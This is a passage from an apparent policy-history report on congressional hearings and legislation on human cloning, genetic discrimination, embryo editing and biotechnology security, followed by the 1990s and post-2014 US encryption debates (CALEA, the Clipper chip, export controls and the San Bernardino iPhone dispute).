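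The FDA filled part of the gap. In early 1998 its acting head said that the agency already had authority over human cloning, and later that year it told researchers that anyone attempting it would first need FDA permission. The agency reasoned that a cloned embryo meant to be implanted in a womb is an experimental biological product, like a vaccine or a cell therapy. An FDA official repeated this at the March 2001 hearing and added that the agency would not allow any such experiment because safety questions were unresolved.

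No court has tested the FDA's claim of authority over human cloning. Because the agency judges safety and effectiveness, it would have a hard time refusing a safe method just because most people find cloning wrong. Still, the claim made a statute less pressing. Congress passed nothing, which left research alone, as Wilmut had asked, but also meant that the bioethics commission did not get the ban it had requested.

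### Genetic discrimination

A month before his gene-therapy hearing, Gore held one on employers who might test workers' genes, published as the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Genetic Screening in the Workplace* (1982). Thirteen years passed before Representative Louise Slaughter of New York introduced a bill on genetic discrimination in health insurance, in December 1995, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*. Congress took another 12 and a half years to pass a law.

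Geneticists and patient groups consistently asked Congress to stop health insurers and employers from using genetic information. They argued that the practice was unfair and that people were refusing tests and staying out of studies for fear of it. Francis Collins, who ran the federal genome project, repeatedly made this case to committees. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, answered that documented cases of discrimination were rare, that disability law already covered them, and that a new law would invite lawsuits.

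The case for a law against genetic discrimination grew stronger over those years. A 1996 health-insurance law was the first federal statute to address the problem, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), but it left large gaps. In 2001 the government sued the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe for secretly running genetic tests on workers with wrist injuries, which gave advocates an actual example. Scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003. President Bush supported a law, as did every senator who voted on one. The bills stalled in the House, as shown by the vote history, which comes mostly from the Congressional Research Service (2008).

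| Congress | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | Passed, 95–0 | Hearings, no floor vote |
| 2005–06 | Passed, 98–0 | Bills introduced, no floor vote |
| 2007–08 | Passed, 95–0 | Passed, 420–3; final version, 414–1 |

Democrats won the House in the 2006 elections, and Slaughter became chair of the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. The House passed her bill in April 2007. Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma then held it up over employers' exposure to lawsuits. In March 2008 the House attached the text to a bill on mental-health insurance. The sponsors eventually agreed to separate the rules for insurers more clearly from those for employers, and the Senate passed the bill on April 24.

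President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act on May 21, 2008. The law prohibits health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information (Jones and Sarata, *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)*, 2008). It does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance.

The scientists' testimony explains the law's contents much better than its timing. The House had heard the same arguments under its previous leaders and had not voted. But witnesses kept making a specific request until a majority supported it. One of the railway's workers, David Escher, described his experience to a House subcommittee in January 2007, three months before the vote.

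### Embryo editing and the spending-bill rider

In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported that they had edited genes in human embryos that could not have developed into babies. On June 16 a House science subcommittee heard from Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the CRISPR editing technique, and Victor Dzau, president of the Institute of Medicine, along with a geneticist and a bioethicist. Doudna wanted laboratory research to continue and clinical use to wait while scientists and the public discussed it. Dzau described a study that the national academies were planning.

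The next day members of a different committee, Appropriations, introduced an FDA spending bill that would have stopped the agency from evaluating applications to edit embryos. According to *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015), the bill also directed the FDA to have a committee that included religious experts examine a coming report on embryos with three genetic parents. Congress enacted the ban on FDA review that December, six months after the hearing, as a rider, a condition that a spending bill places on how an agency uses its money. The hearing cannot have been the source of the ban, because Appropriations staff must have written the bill before Doudna spoke.

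A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product in people first files an application with the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. If the U.S. Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money on reviewing embryo applications, trials might have been allowed to start because the agency had not objected. The rider, Section 734 of the spending law that Congress passed in November 2025, prevents this by forbidding the FDA to acknowledge any application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The application is "deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start, and the section also bars the exemption a trial needs from taking effect.

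The rider contains no criminal penalty. Like the FDA's cloning policy, it treats putting an altered embryo in a womb as an experiment that needs FDA permission. It does not restrict privately funded laboratory work on embryos that are not implanted, which may be why it passed where the cloning bans failed. Opponents of embryo research got a bar on clinical use, researchers could continue their laboratory work, and no senator had to vote on the issue separately. The rider also covers a technique for preventing inherited mitochondrial disease, which replaces a small part of the mother's DNA with a donor's and which Britain legalized in 2015.

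The rider lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so Congress has to renew it. In 2019, months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, a House subcommittee dropped the rider. Representative Robert Aderholt of Alabama moved to put it back. According to Roll Call (2019), Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, complained that the rider denied every application regardless of merit, but accepted the amendment. Sanford Bishop, who had taken the rider out, came to see it as a safeguard until the committees with authority over the subject wrote a policy, which they have not done. *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) had urged Congress to keep the rider.

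The rider was still in force in early December 2026, but only under a temporary funding law. The 2026 spending year ended on September 30, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) extends the FDA's funding, with the same conditions, through December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that members expect another extension into February or March. An ordinary extension would keep the rider in force. The House's FDA spending bill for 2027 also repeats it (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*).

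Startups are a new and growing source of pressure to drop it. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

### The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

Congress has done more lately on biotechnology as a matter of competition with China. It created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in a 2021 defense law, and the commission published its main report in April 2025. Most of what Congress has since enacted came in the defense law that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025:

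- The BIOSECURE Act stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "companies of concern", and bars contractors and grant recipients from using them in federal work, as Ropes & Gray (2026) explain. Members had been arguing over versions of it for about two years, so the April 2025 report was not its origin.
- The Pentagon must set up a Biotechnology Management Office, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), and prepare a national security strategy for the field.

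According to the commission's newsletter, NSCEB (2026), 26 provisions signed into law by June 1, 2026, reflect its recommendations "in full or in part", a generous way to count. Unlike the ethics board of the 1980s, the commission has sitting members of Congress and outside experts on one panel, and its chair, Senator Todd Young, can introduce its proposals as bills. The proposals can also be attached to the annual defense bill. In June 2026 the armed services committees of both chambers included more of the commission's ideas in their drafts of the next defense bill, including prizes for military biotechnology research.

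## Encryption in the 1990s

Researchers asked for some of the limits on their own work in biotechnology, but in the 1990s disputes over encryption, the requests for limits came from the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Officials from both agencies asked Congress to preserve the government's access to private messages. Software companies, civil-liberties groups and most of the cryptographers who testified opposed the request. Congress passed one law, on wiretaps, and the Clinton administration settled the other disputes using its existing powers.

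### Keys, escrow and export licenses

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A computer's key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student linked 250 computers and broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to Nunno (1998), in *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's standard since 1977, is 65,536 times harder to guess, and in 1997 thousands of linked computers took five months to break one. The House Judiciary Committee, in *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), repeated an estimate that breaking a 128-bit key would take millions of years.

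Until the 1970s, strong encryption was mostly limited to governments, and people exchanging encrypted messages had to share a secret key in advance. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that uses two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the first key, but only the recipient has the second, which decrypts it. Strangers could now communicate privately, which online commerce would need, but police with a valid wiretap order might be unable to understand what they intercepted.

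The government responded with key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each key and gives it to the authorities when they have legal permission to read a message. Critics objected that a store of copied keys would tempt thieves and dishonest officials, and that foreign customers would not buy products that US agencies could open. By 1996 officials were calling the idea "key recovery" and stressing that users who lost a key could get it back.

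No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, but the government could restrict exports. The State Department classed most encryption as a munition and generally let companies sell only 40-bit products abroad, with exceptions for banks and a few others. Many companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans could buy. Even posting a program online could count as an export. Customs agents investigated Philip Zimmermann after PGP, the free encryption program he wrote, spread overseas. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

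### The 1994 wiretap act

Police had long tapped telephones by connecting equipment to the suspect's line. Digital switching, cellular phones and call forwarding made this harder, since a forwarded call might never reach the line police were tapping. By March 1994, the FBI had been arguing with telephone companies and privacy groups about a new law for two years. On March 18, its director, Louis Freeh, testified to a joint hearing of a House and a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said that without a new law, the ability to protect the public would be "gravely eroded", according to a Reuters report that Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list.

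The other scheduled witnesses were Roy Neel of the United States Telephone Association; Jerry Berman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group; and a district attorney, according to the announcement *Congressional Hearings on FBI Digital Telephony proposal* (1994). The chairs of the two subcommittees, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Representative Don Edwards of California, introduced a bill on August 9 and held another joint hearing on it two days later (Farber, 1994, *House/Senate Joint Hearing Considers Digital Telephony Bill*). A House telecommunications subcommittee held a hearing on September 13 that dealt mainly with who should pay, according to EFF (1994). Congress passed the bill in early October, and President Clinton signed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) on October 25.

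The act has four main parts, and each reflects something that one side wanted:

- **Duty to assist.** Telephone carriers must be able to isolate a suspect's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authority. This was Freeh's main request.
- **Funding.** The government pays the reasonable cost of altering equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995, and Congress authorized $500 million for it. Carriers generally pay for newer equipment. The telephone companies had wanted the government to bear the cost, and they got about half of that.
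- **Scope.** The act leaves out "information services", which then included email and online services. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4922* did let federal regulators add a service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. Berman's group had pressed to keep online services out.
- **Encryption.** A carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The House Judiciary Committee explained in its report on the bill that a carrier could even offer encryption that it had no means of undoing.

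Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history written for a think tank that favors strong encryption, attribute the encryption clause to heavy pressure from privacy advocates. This is credible because the clause closely matches what those groups wanted. The effect of the testimony is harder to separate from that of the negotiations that produced the bill's text. The hearings put each side's demands on the record, and the timing fits, since the March witnesses spoke five months before the bill existed and the two chairs who heard them wrote it. But the same organizations were also negotiating with the sponsors' staff, and the FBI had been making its request since before the hearings.

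Privacy groups disagreed about the bargain. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposed the act, and Berman left EFF soon after it passed and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology. Implementation was slow. The act required the Attorney General to report each year on government payments to carriers, and EPIC (1995) complained that the FBI had not produced the report. The telephone companies' association sued over the FBI's rules in August 1998, according to the course history in MIT OpenCourseWare's *1995-97* (2005). The next month regulators extended the carriers' deadline from October 1998 to June 2000.

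### The Clipper chip

CALEA let the police collect a call but did not ensure that they could understand it. The administration already had a plan for that. In 1992 AT&T had announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market, and the government wanted to put its own encryption into such phones before unreadable ones became common. On April 16, 1993, the White House presented the Clipper chip, which worked as follows:

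1. The maker gave each chip a serial number and a secret key. The government split a copy of that key in two, and the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency, each kept one half.
2. When two people began a secure call, their phones agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chips used it to scramble the voices with Skipjack, a classified NSA method.
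3. Each chip also sent a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the temporary key, locked with the chip's own secret key, along with the serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a number for detecting errors.
4. The chip at the other end tested the checksum and would not decrypt the call if the test failed.
5. Police with legal authority could read the serial number from the block, collect the two halves of the secret key, put them together, unlock the temporary key and listen.

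Companies could choose whether to use the chip, but the government planned to buy enough Clipper phones to make it the usual choice. Skeptics suspected, with reason, that a ban on other encryption would follow. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes FBI documents, obtained under freedom-of-information law, in which the bureau held that this type of encryption would have to be mandatory.

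Diffie told Congress in May 1993 that the Clipper plan was "at best premature" and could damage business security and civil rights without helping the police. He objected that escrow restored the dependence on a third party that his invention had removed. NIST asked for public comments that summer and received 320, two of them favorable, according to Kehl and colleagues. The agency still adopted the chip's design as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. A poll the next month found that 80 percent of Americans opposed Clipper.

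Diffie testified again on May 3, 1994, this time to Leahy's Senate subcommittee, which also heard from officials of the NSA and the Justice Department. Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. A month later, the public learned that a criminal could use the government's code and still keep the police out. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, whose phones contained the chip, had found this by testing a related device for encrypting computer data. The device checked access fields with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze had a computer send made-up fields until one passed. The receiving device then worked normally, but the field contained nothing that police could use. The process took about 42 minutes on average, which was too long to wait before a phone call but acceptable for a file or an email.

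Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from both sides of the dispute, and none of them called it decisive. Blaze found the flaw after the hostile comments and the poll, and engineers could have fixed it by lengthening the checksum. The discovery did embarrass officials who had asked the public to trust a secret design. In July 1994 the administration agreed to work with companies on a different system for computer data, with private firms holding the keys. The Clipper standard remained in effect, but few people outside the government bought the phones.

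The administration had not needed legislation to introduce Clipper, and Congress passed no law for or against it. The hearings gave Diffie and Leahy a platform for objections that the computer industry's trade association, three dozen cryptographers and privacy experts, and tens of thousands of petitioners also made directly to the White House. Officials revised the escrow idea in 1995 and again in 1996, and opponents called the new versions Clipper II and Clipper III.

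### Export controls in Congress

With no attractive product to offer, the administration relied mainly on export licenses to promote escrow. In November 1993, Representative Maria Cantwell, a Democrat whose Washington State district included Microsoft's headquarters, introduced a bill to free mass-market encryption software from most export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee put her proposal into a larger export bill, and the Intelligence Committee took it out. Vice President Al Gore, who had held the gene-therapy hearings as a congressman, then wrote to her offering the private escrow system and further study of export controls. In July 1994 she agreed not to force a floor vote, and the larger bill died, but the threat of a vote had helped to obtain a concession on Clipper.

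Congress had also ordered an outside study, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, which appeared in May 1996. Most of the panel had security clearances and had heard the government's secret evidence. They concluded that this evidence did not change the overall argument, so the debate could take place in public. This weakened a common argument for the controls, that critics would change their minds if they knew what officials knew. The panel advised against any law restricting encryption inside the United States. It wanted export controls relaxed in stages but not abolished, and thought the government should experiment with escrow before promoting it widely.

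The administration quickly distanced itself from the report. In October 1996, however, Gore announced looser export rules, which he described as broadly consistent with the report and as meeting "many of the objectives of pending Congressional legislation". The table shows the rules from that point on, mostly as they appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| Rules | What companies could generally export |
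|---|---|
| Until late 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| From December 1996 | 56 bits for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 changes | 56 bits with no such promise; any length to insurers, health-care users and US companies' foreign subsidiaries, among others |
| From January 2000 | Any length to nongovernment buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries the US listed as supporting terrorism |

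Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in March 1996. It would have confirmed Americans' right to use any encryption, banned compulsory key escrow and removed most controls on encryption exports. The Judiciary Committee held a hearing on it that September, and a subcommittee heard twelve more witnesses in March 1997. Executives from Microsoft and Netscape argued for the bill alongside civil-liberties groups and conservatives such as Phyllis Schlafly and Grover Norquist. Officials from the NSA and the Commerce and Justice departments defended the administration's policy.

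In each of the next two Congresses, the House sent the bill to five committees, which rewrote it in incompatible ways.

| House committee | 1997 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Kept the ban on compulsory escrow; left exports to others | Made no changes |
| International Relations | Widened the export relief; rejected a national-security exception, 13–22 | Kept the relief, with longer reviews and more grounds for refusal |
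| National Security (Armed Services by 1999) | Let the president set the strongest exportable encryption, 45–1 | Allowed strict export controls |
| Intelligence | Required new products to give police immediate access from 2000 | Allowed strict export controls |
| Commerce | Rejected limits on domestic use, 16–35 | Kept the relief, but let officials block exports that would harm national security |

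On September 3, 1997, Freeh told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into their products, including those sold in the United States. Nunno reports that a draft bill with similar provisions, dated a week earlier, was already in circulation. Gore's office described the draft as technical help that Congress had requested. The House Intelligence Committee approved much the same requirement eight days after Freeh spoke. Its version was not necessarily a result of his testimony, since members could already read the proposal. The day after the hearing, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's export chief, said that Freeh spoke only for the FBI.

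The House Rules Committee had to decide which version, if any, would go to the floor, and it sent none in either Congress. The Senate did not pass a bill either. In June 1997 its Commerce Committee voted 12 to 8 against a bill by Conrad Burns of Montana to relax controls, and approved one by John McCain that used government purchasing and export rules to encourage key recovery. By 1999 McCain had changed his position. The committee approved his new bill, which would have relaxed controls much further, without amendment, but the full Senate did not take it up.

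The House bill had meanwhile gained support. The House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (2000), the record of a March 1999 hearing, lists leaders of both parties as cosponsors, including Dick Armey, Tom DeLay and Richard Gephardt. The total reached 258, well over half the House. Gregson reported in *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House* that a floor debate could come in September. Goodlatte was not worried by the hostile rewrites because only the Judiciary and International Relations committees had authority to change the text, and other committees' versions would count as suggestions.

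On July 1, 1999, the NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, asked the House Armed Services Committee to help stop Goodlatte's bill. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, thanked members for stopping a "steamroller" once before. In the same testimony, printed in the committee's *U.S. Encryption Policy* (1999), he said the administration would probably relax the export rules again within weeks. On September 16 the White House announced that it would let companies export encryption of any key length to most buyers. It also proposed a bill to regulate how the government used keys it obtained and to fund an FBI center for dealing with encryption. The new export rules took effect in January 2000.

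### Why the administration gave way

Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's economic case was decisive. Companies argued that foreign customers would reject products with escrow and buy elsewhere, and that the United States would lose a growing industry. A 1998 study estimated the cost of the existing policy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Reinsch thought everyone understood that escrow could not work if companies did not want it to.

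Jarvis and Martin's findings call for caution because only eleven of the 55 people they asked gave interviews, and those eleven were recalling events more than 20 years old. They also studied why the government gave up on escrow, which they date to about 1997, rather than why it freed exports two years later. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told them that nobody had looked closely at the claim that escrow would ruin sales. He thought a compromise with foreign governments might have been possible. The claim may therefore have succeeded partly because officials had no market research of their own to counter it with.

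Foreign competition made industry's case more believable. A 1997 survey found 653 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, 275 of them using the 56-bit standard that US firms could export only under certain conditions. The American company that owned PGP had a Swiss firm rebuild the program from code printed in a book, which the company could legally send abroad. Escrow also needed other governments' cooperation, and in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse it. The European Commission openly opposed it that October. By then a strict US policy could cost American firms sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to get it.

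The courts added pressure, though it is hard to say how much. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption program, and a federal judge in California ruled that computer source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, four months before the White House announcement. Other rulings favored the government. A judge in Washington dismissed the claims of Philip Karn, an engineer who could legally export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. McConnell said his group never treated the cases as important in the briefings it sent to senior officials, but he left that post in 1997. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, thought the rulings were the main cause of the policy change.

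The January 2000 rules suggest that the speech cases had a narrower effect. The rules specifically eased the export of source code, the subject of the lawsuits, and the next month the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his program online. The government had good reason to settle that issue before a higher court ruled on it. The speech cases do not explain why banks or software companies could sell finished products with 128-bit keys.

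Of the explanations, the threat of a statute involves the hearings most directly. Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in 2003 that the White House dropped Clipper because Congress would otherwise have forced it to. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave Congress little weight, and the threat explains the Clipper decision poorly because no bill came close to passing in 1994. It explains the 1999 export decision much better. Most of the House had sponsored Goodlatte's bill, a floor debate was possible that month, and Gore had acknowledged three years earlier that an export change was a response to pending bills. Hamre had also argued that the coming relaxation made the bill unnecessary.

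But the threat was weaker than one would expect from the number of sponsors. Overriding a veto would have taken 290 votes in the House if every member voted, and two committees had replaced the bill with its near opposite. Hearings kept attention on the bill, but they also gave the NSA and FBI a friendly audience for their arguments to delay it. Congress probably affected the timing and breadth of the 1999 change more than the direction of policy, which had been moving toward looser controls since 1996.

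No single witness's testimony explains the result. The companies' representatives came closest to getting what they had asked for, but they also made their case through lobbyists, trade associations and meetings with the president. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, made it to Clinton at a fundraising event in 1997. Clinton told him that Bidzos had the better argument but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution.

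Because the SAFE Act never passed, the export rules remained regulations that a later administration could change, and no statute barred the government from seeking compulsory access to encrypted messages. Police sought such access again after 2014. The encryption clause in the 1994 wiretap act was law, but it protected telephone carriers and did not cover companies that make phones or messaging software.

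## Encryption since 2014

In the fall of 2014, Apple released iPhone software that prevented the company from unlocking customers' phones for the police, and Google planned the same for Android. The FBI and local prosecutors asked Congress for help, which revived the debate over key escrow. Since then, Congress has neither required companies to give the police access nor protected their right to refuse.

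### Going dark

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company that carries the message cannot give investigators a readable copy. Device encryption protects data stored on a phone. On an iPhone, the key depends on the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the phone, so an investigator has to guess the passcode on the phone itself. The software slows down repeated guesses, and the owner can set it to erase the data after ten wrong ones.

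James Comey, then the FBI director, called the result "going dark". Judges could still issue warrants, but agents would find nothing they could read. Encryption had long been available to anyone who looked for it. Comey objected that it was now on by default, so it also protected criminals who would never have set it up themselves.

### The 2015 hearings and *Keys Under Doormats*

In April 2015 a House oversight subcommittee heard from an FBI official, a Boston prosecutor and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, told the prosecutor that creating a way in for only the good guys was "technologically stupid". On July 8, Comey and the deputy attorney general, Sally Yates, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. They wanted companies to remain able to answer warrants but did not ask for a law or say how companies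 should do it.

Fifteen security researchers had published their answer a day earlier. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, argued against any requirement for "exceptional access", meaning access for the government on top of the normal users. Eleven of them, including Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, had written a similar paper against key recovery in 1997. They made three technical objections:

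- Good systems now create a fresh key for each conversation and delete it afterward, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Exceptional access would mean keeping those keys, or copies of them.
- Extra features bring extra bugs. An access system would have to work across millions of apps and many countries, and engineers would find its flaws hard to test for because police would use it in secret.
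- Stored keys would attract thieves, as critics of key escrow had warned in the 1990s. Hackers had just stolen millions of personnel files from the federal government, one of the likely keyholders.

Abelson and colleagues also asked which governments would get access and who would decide. Officials had offered no design to examine, so the group listed the questions a proposal would have to answer and said lawmakers should insist on a concrete proposal before going further. The group did not claim to have proved that every possible design would fail.

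In October 2015 Comey told senators that the Obama administration would not seek legislation for the time being. In an email obtained by the *Washington Post*, an intelligence lawyer had written that Congress was hostile to such legislation but that this could change after a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, two attackers inspired by the Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. One left behind a locked iPhone 5C that belonged to his employer, the county. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would turn off the phone's erase function and the delays between guesses, so that the FBI could try passcodes by computer. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to have their orders carried out. Apple refused to comply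 and challenged the order.

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Bob Goodlatte, who had sponsored the SAFE Act in the 1990s, took up the dispute on March 1, 2016. Comey testified alone for three hours, according to the committee's transcript, *The Encryption Tightrope* (2016). He compared the request to asking Apple to "take the vicious guard dog away" while the FBI picked the lock, and said the software would be of little use on newer models. He conceded that a win would serve as a precedent and that a law on American companies would not stop determined criminals from using other encryption. He also conceded that the FBI had made a mistake early on by having the county reset the phone's iCloud password, which ruled out a fresh backup. Asked what Congress should do if the courts turned him down, he said he was not prepared to make a recommendation.

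John Conyers, the senior Democrat, called the court case "little more than an end run around this Committee". The day before, a magistrate in Brooklyn had refused to make Apple unlock a different iPhone, partly because Congress had specified in the 1994 wiretap act which companies must assist with surveillance and had not included companies like Apple.

Three more witnesses followed Comey:

- Bruce Sewell, Apple's general counsel, said the tool would work on every iPhone in use, which contradicted Comey. He wanted Congress to decide the matter but had no bill to suggest. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner told him that all Apple had done was say "no, no, no, no", and that it would not like what Congress wrote.
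- Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy and a co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, said the choice was between two kinds of security. Phones increasingly serve as the login for banks, workplaces and power plants. Apple's phones accept only updates that Apple has signed, and signing is a rare, closely guarded event. If police requests made it a daily chore for junior staff, she expected criminals or foreign governments to slip in updates of their own. She asked Congress to pay for an FBI center with the skill to break into devices without the manufacturer's help.
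- Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said his office was locked out of 205 iPhones, up from 111 the previous November and more than a quarter of those it had examined since the change. He argued that Apple had described its earlier software as both secure and open to warrants, and he wanted Congress to restore that arrangement by law.

The most consequential exchange was about whether the FBI needed Apple's help. Comey testified that no part of the government could open the phone. Darrell Issa, a Republican who had made his money in car alarms, asked whether the FBI had tried copying the phone's memory chip and restoring it after every few wrong guesses. Comey did not know. Four weeks later the Justice Department dropped the case because an outside company had sold the FBI another way to open the phone, for what Senator Dianne Feinstein later said was $900,000. That autumn, a Cambridge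 researcher showed that Issa's method worked on the same model.

The department's inspector general reported in 2018 that Comey's statement had been accurate as far as he knew. But the FBI unit that dealt with outside hackers had begun asking them about the phone only days before the government went to court, and one firm was already about 90 percent of the way to a solution. The FBI later told Congress and the public for months that it had been locked out of nearly 7,800 devices in a year, but in 2018 it admitted that it had counted some more than once. The *Washington Post* put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

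### Bills on police access

Members had already begun drafting when the committee met, and the phone case and later disputes over child abuse produced four main proposals.

| Proposal | What it would have done | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| McCaul–Warner commission bill, 2016 | Set up a 16-member panel of police, industry, privacy and technical experts to recommend a policy within a year | Died in committee |
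| Burr–Feinstein draft, 2016 | Required companies served with a court order to hand over data in "intelligible" form or help make it so | Sponsors never introduced it |
| EARN IT Act, 2020, 2022 and 2023 | Made it easier to sue online services over users' child sexual abuse material | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it each time; no floor vote |
| Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, 2020 | Required device makers and online services to be able to decrypt data under a warrant | Died in committee |

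Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released their draft bill two weeks after the FBI had opened the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone without Apple's help. The draft specified no method for complying, so engineers had nothing to evaluate. The White House declined to support it, and Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster it.

The House Judiciary and Energy and Commerce committees set up a working group instead, which reported on December 20, 2016. Schneier (2016), in *Encryption Working Group Annual Report from the US House of Representatives*, reproduces its four observations, which are that any measure weakening encryption "works against the national interest", that encryption is available worldwide, that no single solution fits every case, and that Congress should encourage police and companies to cooperate. Five members from each party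 signed the House Encryption Working Group's *Encryption Working Group Year-End Report* (2016). Six of the ten, including Sensenbrenner, had attended the March hearing.

Congress returned to police access in December 2019, after Facebook announced plans to encrypt all its messaging. At a Senate Judiciary hearing, the chair, Lindsey Graham, told Apple and Facebook that if they had found no solution within a year, "we will impose our will on you". He introduced both of the 2020 bills in the table. One of them, the EARN IT Act, did not mention encryption. It originally directed a commission led by the attorney general to write best practices against child abuse, and services that ignored them could lose their legal immunity for what users post. Security researchers and civil-liberties groups expected the commission to discourage end-to-end encryption. The committee made the practices voluntary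 and accepted an amendment by Patrick Leahy to keep companies from being liable merely for offering encryption. It then approved the bill 22 to 0.

### What the experts' agreement accomplished

Members of Congress used the researchers' arguments. In his opening statement in 2016, Conyers opposed a mandate, and his first reason was the experts' warning that nobody can build a flaw only the police will use. The working group adopted the same position nine months later. The researchers' demand for a concrete design was also effective because the FBI never produced one, so its allies in Congress were asking for a result they could not describe.

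Researchers were close to unanimous against a mandate but divided on what the police should do instead. In a tweet that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, Christopher Soghoian, the American Civil Liberties Union's technologist, expressed disgust at Landau's suggestion that the FBI do its own hacking. Agencies that rely on hacking have a reason to keep security flaws secret instead of getting them fixed. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, published a design in which each phone would carry its own passcode, encrypted so that only the manufacturer could read it. Most cryptographers who responded thought the manufacturer's key would be too tempting a target.

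Other pressures pushed in the same direction. Conyers's second reason was the cost to American companies, and his third was that terrorists would switch to foreign products. Apple had the money to fight in court, and many customers sympathized with it. Former officials also disagreed with the FBI, including Michael Hayden, who had led the National Security Agency, and Michael Chertoff, who had run the Department of Homeland Security.

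The FBI's purchase explains why the pressure faded in the spring of 2016, but not the administration's decision the previous October. That decision came three months after *Keys Under Doormats* was published, which is the best evidence that the researchers influenced it. However, the administration was also weighing the companies' objections and relations with China. Police later bought unlocking tools from private firms, which made a law less urgent.

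British researchers, including *Keys Under Doormats* co-author Ross Anderson, made similar arguments, but Parliament still passed a law in November 2016 that lets ministers order companies to keep the ability to remove encryption. A British government normally controls its legislature, whereas a US mandate would have needed 60 Senate votes and a willing president. Expert opposition probably mattered more in Washington because a mandate needed broader support to pass there.

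The same obstacles stopped laws to protect encryption. Wyden and several House members repeatedly introduced bills to forbid the government from demanding that companies weaken their products, but none passed. The House voted 293 to 123 in 2014 and 255 to 174 in 2015 to bar the intelligence agencies from spending money on such demands, but Congress left the provision out of the final spending laws. In June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, the House rejected it 198 to 222. The amendment also restricted searches of Americans' communications, so the votes were not only about encryption. The witnesses had not pressed for a statute. Companies could already encrypt whatever they liked, and Sewell had asked only for a debate.

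### The telephone intrusions and Britain's order

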